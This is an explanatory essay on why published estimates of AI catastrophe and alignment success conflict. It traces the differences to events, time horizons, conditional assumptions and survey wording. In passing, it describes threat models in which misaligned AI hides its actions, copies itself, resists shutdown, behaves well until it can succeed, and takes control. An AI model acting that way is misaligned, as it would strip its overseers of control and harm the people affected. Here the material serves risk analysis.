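# What Estimates of AI Alignment Success Measure, and Why They Seem to Conflict

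## What a probability of alignment success refers to

AI alignment is the work of making AI systems act according to human goals and values. Researchers, executives and commentators often estimate the probability that this work will succeed or, more commonly, that AI will cause disaster. Their estimates range from almost zero to almost 100%, and they refer to events as different as the death of everyone on Earth and a loss of human control that need not kill anyone.

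The figures reached a mass audience in September 2026. Jacob Coxon, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic who had earlier worked at its rival OpenAI, resigned on 8 September and wrote on X that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, backed Coxon and estimated the risk: "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade." He added that Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence, meaning AI much more capable than the best humans at nearly all cognitive work. Samuel Marks, another team lead at Anthropic, wrote of extinction "or similarly bad outcomes" in the next few years. The three posts cover three different horizons and at least two different events, though they can look like a single warning when printed together, as they were in Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could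 kill all humans* (2026).

Coxon's post soon drew more than 110 million views, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026). Hubinger had also written that the risk from existing models was low and that the worry was AI that might soon improve itself. GDN Online noted that he did not explain how people would die. Wendy Hall, a computer scientist who advises the UN, suspected that some of it was "PR and marketing", since both companies were preparing to go public.

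Superintelligence calls for its own plan because people might not get a second chance to correct it. Developers can correct a chatbot that misbehaves, but a far more capable system with the wrong aims might hide what it was doing, copy itself and resist shutdown. Many researchers fear AI takeover, in which AI systems that do not share human aims hold lasting control over the world. Takeover and extinction can happen together, but either can happen without the other. A takeover could leave everybody alive, and terrorists could use AI to design a pathogen that wipes out humanity with no AI in charge.

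Reporters quickly set other people's numbers beside Hubinger's. Scribner (2026), in *Here's how AI could kill us all*, listed 99.99% from Roman Yampolskiy, an AI safety researcher; about 20% from Elon Musk; 10 to 25% from Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive; and 10 to 20% from Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel prize for his work on neural networks. Yann LeCun, another pioneer of the field, called any figure a wild guess, though he ranked the danger well below that of nuclear holocaust. TechRadar's *Top AI researcher says AI will end humanity* gives an earlier estimate from him of under 0.01%. These figures are all called p(doom), an informal term for a person's probability of a disastrous outcome from AI, but there is no agreed definition of the disaster. Some people use the term to mean extinction, as Scribner points out, and others include the collapse of civilization or the loss of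 human control.

The speakers' own words differ just as much. Amodei's 25% was for things going "really, really badly", which could cover many outcomes. Musk was more specific at least once. In a March 2025 exchange included in ControlAI's collection of quotations, *AI Industry Leaders*, Senator Cruz asked about killer robots annihilating humanity, and Musk answered "20% likely, maybe 10%", within 5 to 10 years.

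Hinton's estimate has been reported for the most varied events, including AI takeover, human extinction and catastrophic harm, and for horizons from "eventually" down to ten years, but in these reports the number stays between 10 and 20%. In a 2025 interview that Fortune quotes, he gave 10 to 20% as the chance that "these things will take over", and called it a wild guess. CBS News' *Godfather of AI" Geoffrey Hinton warns AI could take control from humans* likewise describes AI "eventually" taking control, with no date. In The Conversation's *Does AI pose an existential risk?* the same 10 to 20% is the chance of human extinction within three decades. Digital Watch's *Are we creating alien beings?* reports 20% for catastrophic harm within 20 years. The day after Hubinger's post, Hinton told the BBC that 10% seemed a not unreasonable figure for extinction within a decade, according to 凤凰网's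 *AI教父”辛顿：AI灾难越来越近，10%概率灭掉人类不是危言耸听* (2026).

### The parts of an estimate

No one can check an estimate, even in principle, unless it specifies an event, a time horizon, the developers and systems it covers, a standard for a good result, and the assumptions behind it. In an estimate of alignment success, the exact event is the success condition.

People confuse the event more often than any other part of an estimate. Paul Christiano, a former head of alignment at OpenAI who has published separate figures for extinction, takeover and a ruined future, warned that same week of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control". Chivers (2026) reported this under the headline *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*. Christiano did think that most people could die if humans lost control of superintelligence, but that is a possible consequence of the event he named,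 and it falls short of extinction.

The horizon is the date by which, or the period in which, the event must happen to count. In Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Roman Yampolskiy*, Fridman asks for the probability that superintelligent AI will destroy human civilization. Yampolskiy first asks, "What's the timeframe?", and Fridman offers a hundred years. Yampolskiy's argument depends on a long period. He compares safe superintelligence to a perpetual motion machine and says it would have to be the most complex software ever written, be right on the first try, and stay free of bugs for a century or more. He grants that people may do a good job with the next few models and that defenders can keep up "for a while". He could therefore give a number far below 99.99% for the next five years without changing his mind.

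Statements about alignment also differ in whose AI they cover. Hubinger's ">10%" covers AI from any developer, while the remark about having no plan concerned Anthropic. The difference matters because Anthropic might align its own systems while a competitor might not. Hubinger also distinguished existing models from future ones, and the ">10%" refers to future models rather than the chatbots now on sale.

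An estimate of alignment success needs a standard for a good result, because humanity could avoid the worst outcome and still fare badly. Yampolskiy lists several futures he would count as bad: everyone is dead; everyone wishes they were dead; people are alive but have nothing meaningful left to do; or people are safe but decide nothing, "like animals in a zoo". A forecaster who asks only whether humans survive will count all but the first as successes. The everyday description of alignment, getting AI to do what we want, doesn't specify whose wants count. As Yampolskiy observes, "we" might mean the system's creator, its owner or humanity as a whole.

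Finally, an estimate depends on assumptions, which often go unstated. "If we build superintelligence without more robust alignment," Christiano wrote, he expected people to lose control of it permanently. This is a conditional estimate, a probability given on the assumption that something else happens. It assumes that someone builds superintelligence and that alignment has not become more robust by then. Scribner reproduces a chart in which experts estimate a 21.5% chance of catastrophic harm from dangerous AI capabilities between 2025 and 2030, assuming that the industry stays on its current path. An all-things-considered estimate, by contrast, allows for everything the forecaster expects, including efforts to reduce the risk. Hubinger attached no condition to the 10%, so it is most naturally read as an all-things-considered estimate.

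Maxwell (2026), in *Anthropic Researcher Says There's 10% Chance of AI Killing 'All Humans'*, kept the event and the horizon but changed Hubinger's "more than 10%" to "10%", which turned a lower bound into a best guess. Maxwell's opening sentence also added "without proper safeguards", which Hubinger had not written. This addition makes an all-things-considered estimate conditional, and a reader may conclude that with safeguards the danger would be smaller than Hubinger thinks it is. The headline of Chen (2026), *10% Chance AI Kills Us by 2030, Warns Jacob Coxon*, credited the number to Coxon, whose post contained no percentage, and brought the date forward to 2030. The article itself gets both the source and the date right. A bare "10%" could be Hubinger's lower bound for extinction, the bottom of Hinton's range for takeover, or the bottom of Amodei's range for catastrophe.

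Some critics would rather not use these numbers at all. Gold (2026), in *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes*, objects that the public hears "10%" from an alignment lead as an expert finding, although nobody has observed an extinction caused by AI and no field has a record of predicting one. Hinton partly agrees. He told the BBC that nobody knows how to make a reasonable estimate, though he thought it would be foolish to put the chance at only 1%. Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, later complained that Hinton's number had no basis in science or research. According to 凤凰网's *辛顿回怼黄仁勋* (2026), Hinton replied that he was not predicting anything and wanted to convey that something very serious could happen. He added that nobody would get into a car with a 10% chance of rolling over.

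Gold is right about the missing track record, which is a good reason not to read much into the difference between one person's 10% and another's 15%. But it still matters what the numbers refer to. Even a gut feeling is about some event, and anyone who puts a percentage on it has the same few obligations as a forecaster with a model.

### Three rules of probability

A hypothetical forecaster might divide the possible futures up to 2100 into the four rows below, which cover every case without overlapping. The numbers are invented.

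| Outcome by 2100 | Probability |
|---|---|
| AI causes the death of all humans | 10% |
| People survive, but AI systems hold lasting control | 15% |
| People survive and keep control, but AI leaves their future permanently and drastically worse | 5% |
| None of these: a good future | 70% |

*A narrower event cannot be likelier than a wider one that contains it.* Our forecaster gives 10% to extinction, 25% to extinction or AI control, and 30% to any of the three bad outcomes. Each event contains the one before it, so its probability must be at least as high. The same rule applies to dates. Extinction by 2100 includes extinction by 2036, so our forecaster can give extinction by 2036 at most 10%. Hubinger's estimate therefore commits him to more than 10% for extinction by 2100. It doesn't commit him to any particular figure for 2030, which he could put at 1%, so a headline that changes the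 date can substantially change the claim.

The rule ranks two events by probability only if one is always a case of the other, and extinction and takeover merely overlap. Hinton may have meant his 10 to 20% for both, over the same period. If so, either almost every takeover kills everyone, or takeovers that people survive are about as likely as extinctions that involve no takeover. It seems more likely that he didn't mean the figure to be that exact.

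*A chance of failure gives a chance of success only if the two are exact opposites.* Subtracting the forecaster's 10% for extinction from 100% gives 90%, the chance that AI does not kill everyone, but the chance of a good future is 70%. Musk treated the two as the same in February 2025, when he put a good outcome at 80% and annihilation at 20%. Those add up to 100%, which leaves no probability for the two middle rows of the table. Musk may think such futures are impossible, or he may have been rounding, as people do in conversation.

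Reading Hubinger's post as a forecast about alignment requires the same care. If the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade is above 10%, the chance that it does not is below 90%. But that remainder includes every future in which nobody builds superintelligence by then, and in those futures the hardest part of alignment has neither succeeded nor failed. Also, an AI system that did exactly what the terrorists with their pathogen asked would add to p(doom), even though it would be perfectly aligned on some definitions.

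*The probability of A differs from the probability of A given B.* The two are connected by a formula:

P(A) = P(A given B) × P(B) + P(A given not B) × P(not B)

Suppose our forecaster gives a 50% chance that someone builds superintelligence by 2100, and thinks the three bad outcomes can happen only if someone does. Those outcomes have a combined probability of 30%, so the chance of a bad outcome given superintelligence is 0.30 ÷ 0.50, or 60%. The chance of a good future is therefore 40% given superintelligence, compared with 70% overall. This forecaster can truthfully put the chance that AI turns out well at 90%, 70% or 40%, depending on whether the question is about survival, a good future, or a good future if someone builds superintelligence.

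Two very different estimates can be compatible if one of them is conditional. Yampolskiy told Fridman that he saw no good long-term outcome "if we create general superintelligences", and that the only way to win was not to play. His 99.99% can therefore be read as the chance of destruction given superintelligence. Someone could accept that figure, think there was a 10% chance of superintelligence arriving early enough to do its damage within the decade, and see no other way for AI to kill everyone. That person's chance of extinction within the decade would be 0.9999 × 0.10, or almost 10%, the low end of Hubinger's estimate. Yampolskiy may not hold these views, but the two percentages alone do not show that he and Hubinger disagree.

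Part of the spread in published estimates may come from different success conditions, and that part would remain even if everyone held the same beliefs about AI. Invented numbers can only show that this is possible. Better evidence comes from forecasters who have given separate figures for several events at once, because each forecaster's beliefs stay the same while the event changes.

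## Extinction, AI takeover and a permanently worse future

Most forecasts of disaster from AI concern extinction, AI takeover or existential catastrophe. Extinction is the death of all humans, though some surveys also count an event that leaves a few thousand people alive. An AI takeover need not kill anyone. An existential catastrophe is extinction or any other permanent and drastic loss of humanity's future potential. Most people would count every AI takeover as an existential catastrophe. The term also covers futures in which people survive and stay in charge but permanently ruin their prospects.

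In a lecture in Toronto in November 2026, Paul Christiano defined AI takeover without mentioning death. AI systems with goals of their own would "call the shots", and even Donald Trump could no more stop them than an ordinary person could stop the US military. Wells (2026) quotes this definition in *Driverless*, along with what Christiano said next. Christiano thought it reasonably likely that many people would die during the transition or soon afterwards, and that a takeover would end human self-determination even if they did not. The deaths are a predicted result of takeover, so somebody could accept the definition and expect none. According to Wells' subtitle, Christiano told Toronto that AI will probably kill most of us. The closest remark in the passages Wells quotes is that an AI accident was the most likely way for most of the audience to die, but the most likely of many causes of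 death can still have a probability well below 50%.

Mass death without an AI takeover is also easy to imagine. Suppose two countries use AI to design new weapons, then attack each other with them. Billions of people die, but every AI system followed its operators' instructions, and the survivors still govern what is left.

The future can also become permanently worse without mass death or an AI takeover. A dictator might use obedient AI to watch everybody and make the regime impossible to overthrow. Most people would live out their lives, and the AI would serve a human. If the regime fell after a thousand years and people then recovered, the damage would not have been permanent, so it would not count as an existential catastrophe, although hardly anyone would call those thousand years a success.

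### Four chances of success from one forecaster

People often asked Christiano how likely a really bad outcome from AI was. In 2023 he replied publicly that the question had many versions with different answers, and he answered several of them.

He put the probability of an AI takeover at 22%. Of this, 15% was for a takeover by AI systems that humans build, and 7% was for a later takeover, after those systems build smarter AI without taking over themselves. He gave 20% to most humans dying within ten years of powerful AI, meaning AI that makes human labor obsolete. Of that, 11% was for deaths through a takeover and 9% for deaths in other ways, such as a more destructive war or terrorism. He gave 46% to humanity irreversibly damaging its future within the same ten years. This is the sum of the 22% for takeover, the 9% for mass death without one, and 15% for anything else, such as people driving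 themselves crazy, a permanent dystopia or unwise commitments.

The numbers fit together like this:

| Outcome | Probability |
|---|---|
| AI takeover, and most humans die | 11% |
| AI takeover, and most humans survive | 11% |
| Most humans die without a takeover | 9% |
| The future is irreversibly damaged in some other way | 15% |
| None of these | 54% |

The second row comes from subtracting 11% from 22%, which is slightly rough because Christiano counted deaths only within ten years of powerful AI but set no such limit on takeover. He later said that almost all of his takeover probability fell within those ten years, and that his views were not precise enough for the difference to matter.

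Each failure figure turns into a chance of success when subtracted from 100%:

| Success condition | Chance of success |
|---|---|
| The AI systems that humans build do not take over | 85% |
| No AI takeover happens, even later | 78% |
| Most humans are still alive ten years after powerful AI | 80% |
| Humanity has not irreversibly damaged its future by then | 54% |

So one person can truthfully report either an 85% or a 54% chance of success without changing their beliefs. If two people shared those beliefs, but one gave the first figure and the other gave the second, they would seem to be an optimist and a pessimist.

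The difference between the 78% and the 80% is less obvious because the numbers are so close, but they use different definitions of success. A takeover that most people survive (11% of possible futures) counts as a failure in the 78% figure and a success in the 80% figure. The opposite is true of a terrible war without a takeover (9%). The two definitions therefore disagree on 20% of possible futures, but the percentages are only two points apart because the disagreements nearly cancel out.

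In about half of the takeovers in Christiano's estimate, most people survive. He thought survival would depend mainly on whether the AI systems cared about humans a little, which he found plausible. But he had not thought deeply about the question, because a world run by AI systems that care only a little about people seemed bad for people even if they survived. Someone who expects AI systems to be completely indifferent could agree with Christiano about the probability of takeover but think extinction much more likely.

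The 85% comes closest to a forecast about alignment, and the 15% it is derived from was the only one of the guesses that Christiano considered related to his day job. But it isn't quite the probability that alignment works, because it includes futures in which nobody solves the problem, either because nobody builds AI capable of taking over or because somebody builds a badly misaligned system that others notice and shut down. It also includes the 7% of futures in which a later generation of AI takes over although the AI that humans build does not, which many researchers would regard as an indirect failure of alignment. Because it is an all-things-considered estimate, it reflects how hard people will try as well as how hard the problem is. Christiano later estimated that the 15% would be about 50% in a world that made no effort to avoid takeover.

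Every takeover by AI that humans build involves a system that doesn't share human aims. The 85% is therefore an upper limit on the chance that all the powerful systems people build are aligned. The chance that researchers find a method of alignment could be higher, since a careless developer might not use it. Success at alignment also doesn't guarantee the outcome that the 54% refers to, because the dictator's AI was perfectly obedient.

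Christiano also warned readers to treat his numbers as having 0.5 significant figures, which is less precision than even a round number such as 20% implies. He said that he might give 50% one day, 66% the next and 33% the day after, usually without having learned anything in between. The gap between 78% and 80% is therefore meaningless. The order of some of the figures is more reliable than their size. Christiano counts every takeover as irreversible damage, so if he is consistent, he must give irreversible damage at least as high a probability as takeover. Takeover and mass death have no such relationship, and their order could easily reverse on another day.

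He has since become more worried. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) estimated the risk of catastrophic and irreversible loss of control at 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three. The 15% is a much stronger claim than his similar figure from 2023, which had no deadline. His estimate for all time must now be at least 15%, and is presumably a good deal higher.

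Two months later he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that the risk of takeover over the next year was more like 10% than 1% (Patel, 2026, *Paul Christiano*). That same month, *OpenAI Board Member Warns Public They Could Be “Dead or Enslaved”* (Wilkins, 2026) quoted him as giving "maybe 20 percent" to the broader possibility that, within a year, misaligned AI would stop people going about their lives because they were dead, enslaved or suffering from collateral damage. A failed takeover attempt could cause collateral damage, so 20% for the broad event is compatible with 10% for takeover. The move from 4% to about 10% is harder to explain by definitions, because the event and the period are nearly the same. Either he changed his mind in those two months or the number drifted, as he had said such numbers do.

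### What forecasters said in 2022

Christiano's figures show how much one person's estimate can change depending on which event is being estimated. Answers from groups of people to several precisely worded questions can help show whether the choice of event matters as much for others. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to make forecasts more accurate, collected such answers in its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. The 169 participants were experts in various risks and superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions, mostly about politics and economics over short periods. They worked in teams through four stages, discussed and revised their forecasts, and wrote down their reasons. The organizers gave prizes for good explanations.

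They also wanted to reward accuracy, but nobody can wait until 2100 to pay out. For dates after 2030 they therefore used reciprocal scoring, in which participants also predict what the other participants will forecast, and those who come closest score highest. Hadshar, who wrote an account of the AI results with the institute, gives these medians:

| Event caused by AI | Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
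|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than 10% of humans die within five years | Superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| More than 10% of humans die within five years | AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| Fewer than 5,000 humans remain | Superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| Fewer than 5,000 humans remain | AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

For 2100, the superforecasters' median for the wider catastrophe is almost six times their median for extinction, and the experts' is four times theirs. The experts' median is about six times the superforecasters' for catastrophe and about eight times for extinction. The choice of event therefore matters about as much as the choice of group, and the two effects can cancel out. The superforecasters' 2.13% for the death of a tenth of humanity is close to the experts' 3% for the death of practically everyone, so a reader who saw only the two numbers might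 wrongly think that the groups agreed.

The teams' explanations suggest why the estimates for the two events differ so much. Skeptics pointed out that millions of people live in very remote places, and that an AI would gain little by hunting them down and killing them. Others replied that AI might not need to hunt anybody down, because it could use up resources that people need or change the climate to suit machines. These arguments are about how a disaster would end, so people who disagree about them can still agree on how likely a disaster is to begin.

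The participants who best predicted other people's forecasts tended to give lower estimates of risk. The median estimate for extinction by 2100 was 0.088% in the top fifth of superforecasters and 0.24% in the top fifth of experts, which was only five people. Hadshar notes that the superforecasters' advantage came from predicting each other. A small group of people who often discuss forecasts might do that well without knowing more about AI, so the lower estimates may not mean that better judges were less worried.

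One of the two main issues in the tournament was whether advanced AI would arrive in time, so the superforecasters' low figures depend partly on an expectation of slow progress. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, October 2026) compared forecasts with the previous 18 months of progress and found that superforecasters and the general public had underestimated it most. AI experts had also underestimated it, but by less.

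It can't be the whole explanation, though, because superforecasters thought extinction unlikely even when asked to assume advanced AI. After the tournament, the institute asked participants to assume that AI able to replace human labor cheaply, or to transform the world about as much, would exist by 2070. The superforecasters who replied raised their median for extinction by 2100 from 0.225% to 1%, and the experts raised theirs from 2% to 6%. The new question covered human extinction from any cause, not only AI, which may account for some of the increase.

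None of the tournament's questions on AI catastrophe and extinction covers a takeover that leaves people alive. The superforecasters put the chance that AI wipes out humanity by 2100 at 0.38%, which leaves a 99.62% chance that it does not. That 99.62% includes futures in which AI has taken over but people survive, so it doesn't show that the superforecasters were nearly certain people would still be in control.

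The institute later gathered some evidence about that kind of future. For *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues brought together 22 people who disagreed about the danger. The concerned group, all experts, put the probability of an existential catastrophe caused by AI before 2100 at 20%. The skeptics, mostly superforecasters, put it at 0.12%. Existential catastrophe here meant extinction or a collapse from which humanity never recovers. This is narrower than the usual definition and excludes a comfortable life under AI rule.

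The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* also reports forecasts for a broader event, that AI would have severe negative effects over the next thousand years through a major fall in population, very low self-reported well-being or extinction. The skeptics' median was 30% and the concerned group's was 40%. Because this question changed both the event and the time horizon, nobody can tell how much each change contributed to the convergence. The skeptics were confident that AI would not destroy humanity this century, but evidently not that it would turn out well.

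### A narrower event with a higher number

So far the wider events have had the higher probabilities, as they should, except in a large survey of AI researchers. In autumn 2023 the research group AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 people who had published in leading AI venues, about 15% of those it contacted. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) includes their answers to three similar questions about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Each person saw only one of the three.

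| What causes the disaster | Answers | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI systems | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |
| Future AI advances, within the next 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |

All three questions combine extinction with severe disempowerment. A researcher who answers 10% could be thinking of AI killing everyone or of AI ruling over people who are still alive, and the survey doesn't record which.

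The result for loss of control is odd because its median was twice as high as that for the broader question about AI advances. Any disaster caused by people's inability to control advanced AI is also a disaster caused by AI advances, but people could destroy themselves with AI that they control. The question about control therefore describes a narrower event, which cannot be more likely than the broader one. In 2022, AI Impacts had asked smaller groups the same two questions and got the same medians, 5% for the broader question and 10% for the narrower one.

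The narrower definition produced the higher figure, so some other factor must have more than offset the definition's effect. If the respondents had all taken the words literally and the groups had held similar beliefs, the narrower definition would have lowered the figure or left it unchanged.

Luck in who saw which question probably doesn't fully explain the difference. The two means differ by 3.2 percentage points, about 2.7 times the standard error of the difference, which would be rare by chance if AI Impacts assigned the questions at random. The doubling of the median exaggerates the effect, because people like to answer in round numbers such as 5% and 10%, and a modest shift in answers can move the median from one to the other. The share of researchers who gave at least 10% varied only from about 41% to 51% across the three wordings.

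The wording of the question probably affected the answers. Mentioning loss of control gives people a specific story to think about, and a specific story often feels more likely than a vague description that includes it. Some researchers may also have read the question as asking how likely disaster would be if humans couldn't control AI, which could easily be higher than the overall chance of disaster. The survey data don't show how much each explanation contributed.

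AI Impacts asked the same researchers to assume that AI will at some point reach a high level of ability, and to divide 100% among long-run outcomes from extremely good to extremely bad. The mean for "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)" was 9%, lower than the mean for any of the three questions in the table. This is also puzzling, because the outcome sounds at least as broad and the question takes advanced AI for granted. Having to leave room for good outcomes may have made people's estimates more moderate. An experiment that AI Impacts cites found a far larger effect from how the question was asked. College graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI differed by nearly six orders of magnitude, and were much lower after they saw the odds of some other rare events.

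The choice of respondents can affect an estimate more than the wording of the question. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) asked the broad AI Impacts question at a Harvard event in March 2026, where Soares was presenting the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Among the 89 attendees who answered both before and after the event, the median rose from the 40–60% range to the 60–80% range, compared with 5% for the researchers. Kestin and Soares also asked respondents to assume that AI companies would go largely unimpeded, and their survey took place more than two years after the researchers'. But the most likely reason for most of the gap is that people who choose to attend a talk about such a book are already worried about AI.

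### How many deaths make a catastrophe

In May and June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its regular panel of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public about major risks. The panel used nearly the same definition of catastrophe as the 2022 tournament. Over a tenth of humanity had to die within five years, with AI as the direct cause. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gives the experts' median forecasts under slow AI progress, where AI is a capable assistant, and under rapid progress by 2030, where it matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical tasks. It also gives forecasts for a much smaller event, in which AI causes at least 50 deaths or $100 billion of damage.

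In September the Forecasting Research Institute added forecasts made by AI. Its *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) uses the median forecast of four leading models: GPT-6 Astra, Fable 5.1, Opus 5 and GPT-5.5 Pro. According to the institute's *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026), each model searches the web and then submits its probabilities with a short explanation, and the institute repeats the exercise weekly. The table shows both sets of forecasts.

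| Event caused by AI | Forecasters | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Over 10% of people die within five years | Experts, no scenario assumed | 0.3% | 2% | 5% |
| Over 10% of people die within five years | Experts, if progress is slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Over 10% of people die within five years | Experts, if progress is rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |
| At least 10% of people die | AI models | 0.47% | 6% | 12.3% |
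| At least 50 deaths or $100 billion of damage | Experts | – | 62% | – |

The experts put the chance of the smaller event by 2050 at 62% and the chance of the catastrophe by then at 2%, though a headline might call either one a "major AI disaster". Superforecasters gave the smaller event a 70% chance and the public gave it 35%. The experts' estimates imply a 38% chance of success if success means that AI causes no serious accident before 2050, and a 98% chance if it means avoiding the death of a tenth of humanity.

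Studies also define "catastrophic" differently. In MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, experts thought that 18 of 24 types of AI risk each had more than a 10% chance of leading to catastrophic outcomes by 2030 if nobody took extra precautions. An outcome could count as catastrophic in that study if it killed more than a million people, cost more than $100 billion or brought about the collapse of democratic norms. The institute's 0.3% was for the death of a tenth of humanity, which is more than 800 million people. The experts may well disagree, but comparing those two numbers can't show whether they do.

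Comparing the institute's own figures over time is also risky. The experts' median for a catastrophe by 2100 was 12% in 2022 and 5% in 2026, while AI became far more capable. It would be surprising if that progress had reassured experts so much. The institute recruited the two groups separately and used long team discussions in 2022 but a survey in 2026, so the fall may be due more to who answered and how than to any change of opinion.

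The four AI models had identical instructions, but their estimates of the chance of a catastrophe by 2050 ranged from 1.5% (Opus 5) to 7.5% (GPT-6 Astra). The institute argues that these estimates should be taken seriously because an AI model matched superforecasters on the institute's forecasting benchmark in July 2026. That result is evidence of skill, but a benchmark can only score questions whose answers are already known, so it can't show that any person or AI model is good at predicting 2100.

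The institute's announcement also shows how easily the event being estimated can change. It contrasts the panel's low numbers with a 25% chance of human extinction, which it attributes to Dario Amodei, although his own words were vaguer. If he meant extinction, he must also put the chance that a tenth of humanity dies at 25% or more, and he clearly disagrees with the panel. If he meant to include takeovers, dictatorships and other disasters that most people survive, they may disagree much less. The automated forecasts treat human disempowerment by AI as a separate question, so the 12.3% for a catastrophe by 2100 excludes a takeover that nearly everyone survives.

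Forecasts of smaller events are useful partly because people can check them. In *The problem with P(doom)*, Harford (2026) recalls the psychologist Philip Tetlock's advice to forecasters to define the event, set a deadline and wait. Harford calls this "not wholly satisfactory" when the event is the death of all humans. But people can count deaths and financial losses from AI well before 2050, and could use those counts to learn whether a group of forecasters tends to be too alarmed or too calm. They would learn less about takeover, which might happen without many smaller disasters first, particularly if the AI systems had reason to behave well until they could succeed.

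## Avoiding catastrophe and solving alignment in full

Humanity could avoid extinction, AI takeover and every other existential catastrophe without anyone solving alignment. Governments might ban superintelligence, or it might prove too hard to build. The chance that humanity survives AI is therefore different from the chance that researchers learn to make superintelligence safe, although people call both "alignment success".

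### Avoiding, handling and solving

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2025), in *What is it to solve the alignment problem?*, builds his definitions around two goals. One is safety, by which he means only that no AI takeover happens. (He prefers the phrase "loss of control", since many AI systems with different aims could end up with all the power without ever working together.) The other is access to the main benefits of superintelligence, such as cures for diseases and very good advice. A takeover counts as failure. If there hasn't been one, people have done one of three things:

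- They have *avoided* the alignment problem if they never built superintelligent agents, meaning superintelligence that makes and carries out plans.
- They have *handled* it if they built such agents but cannot safely get them to use their most valuable abilities.
- They have *solved* it if they built such agents, can safely put those abilities to work, and so have the main benefits within reach.

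A full solution in this sense is a method that would keep even superintelligent AI safe and let people use its abilities. Each box in the table contains a test case, and several come from Carlsmith's earlier draft, *What is it to solve the alignment problem? (Notes)* (2024).

| | Main benefits out of reach | Main benefits within reach |
|---|---|---|
| Avoided | A lasting worldwide ban on superintelligence | The same ban, but huge numbers of slightly better-than-human AI systems do most of what superintelligence could have done |
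| Handled | A superintelligent agent in a sealed box that nobody ever consults | The same sealed box, while detailed simulations of human brains do the research |
| Solved | Impossible by definition | Superintelligent assistants that safely do what people ask |

Carlsmith calls survival without the benefits "costly non-failure" and survival with them "victory", so by his definitions, people can achieve victory without solving alignment. The world is currently avoiding the problem, though he doubts this will last much longer.

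Suppose a forecaster gives 25% to AI takeover, 35% to avoiding the problem, 10% to handling it and 30% to solving it, and thinks that only superintelligent agents could take over. The chance of no takeover is 75%, and the chance of a full solution is 30%. If someone builds superintelligent agents, the chance of a full solution is 0.30 ÷ 0.65, or about 46%. Any of these three figures could appear in a headline as the chance that alignment succeeds.

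Carlsmith's definition of solving alignment is also more lenient than it sounds. Access to the benefits of superintelligent AI counts even if nobody uses it, so a totalitarian regime that could cure cancer with the AI but uses it to spy on people instead has solved the alignment problem. A solution can also come too late to prevent a takeover. One developer might gain safe use of a superintelligent agent while another developer's rogue AI is already spreading, and the rogue AI might take over a month later. The chance that somebody solves alignment could therefore be higher than the chance that AI never takes over.

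### The highest and lowest standards

Some people ask much more of a solution. Carlsmith recalls in his notes that early writing on alignment left him picturing an AI so trustworthy that people would happily give it almost unlimited power. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to work on alignment, describes such a system in *AGI Ruin* (2022). It would want exactly what humanity would want if humanity knew more and had thought longer, so people could let it run the whole future with no way to stop it.

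The case for such a demanding standard assumes that nobody can contain a superintelligence or correct it once it is running, that it will therefore pursue its goals to the extreme, and that a small mistake in those goals could then cause a catastrophe. Carlsmith doubts most of these assumptions. He thinks people may be able to restrict what an AI can do, give it firm rules such as not lying, and keep the ability to shut it down. An AI with imperfect goals could then still be safe and useful, much as an honest accountant can be useful to a client with different politics.

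He also sets aside some less extreme demands. A solution in his sense doesn't have to work for the most intelligent AI that physics allows, be so easy to adopt that reckless competitors gain nothing by skipping it, or keep people safe forever. Anyone who had solved the smaller problem could ask their superintelligent assistants for help with these larger ones. The assistants might say they can't solve them either, but humans working alone would hardly have done better.

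Yudkowsky's own minimum is far lower. He writes that "if there are any survivors, you solved alignment." He would accept a powerful AGI (artificial general intelligence, AI with roughly the full range of human mental abilities) that "carries out some pivotal superhuman engineering task" with less than a 50% chance of killing more than a billion people.

The standard allows for many deaths, but it requires an AI powerful enough to carry out a pivotal task, by which he means one that stops everybody else from building an AI that destroys the world. His usual example is burning all the world's GPUs, the chips on which AI runs, though he says he doesn't advocate this and uses it only to show roughly how much power the task would take. A weaker AI might be safe, but it couldn't stop a competitor from destroying the world six months later.

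Yudkowsky's two statements are also different tests. The one about a billion deaths concerns the risk before anybody runs the AI, while the one about survivors concerns the result. An AI with a 40% chance of killing a billion people passes the first test but might still kill everyone. If a forecaster gives a 50% chance that somebody builds and runs an AI with that risk, the chance that somebody runs it and it doesn't kill a billion people is 0.50 × 0.60, or 30%.

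A person could without contradiction put the chance of an AI fit to control the future forever at 1%, of a full solution in Carlsmith's sense at 35%, and of meeting Yudkowsky's minimum at 60%, because each standard is less demanding than the one before. If asked only whether researchers will solve alignment, this person could sound hopeless or fairly confident, depending on which standard they had in mind.

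Lowering the standard does not make Yudkowsky much more hopeful, though. He thinks an AI with exactly the right values is out of reach on a first attempt, and that one that merely accepts correction is only somewhat less hopeless. In his view, nearly all the difficulty is in getting the chance that AI kills everyone below near-certainty, and slightly more effort would then bring it under 5%. If he is right, the lenient standard is almost as hard to meet as a much stricter one.

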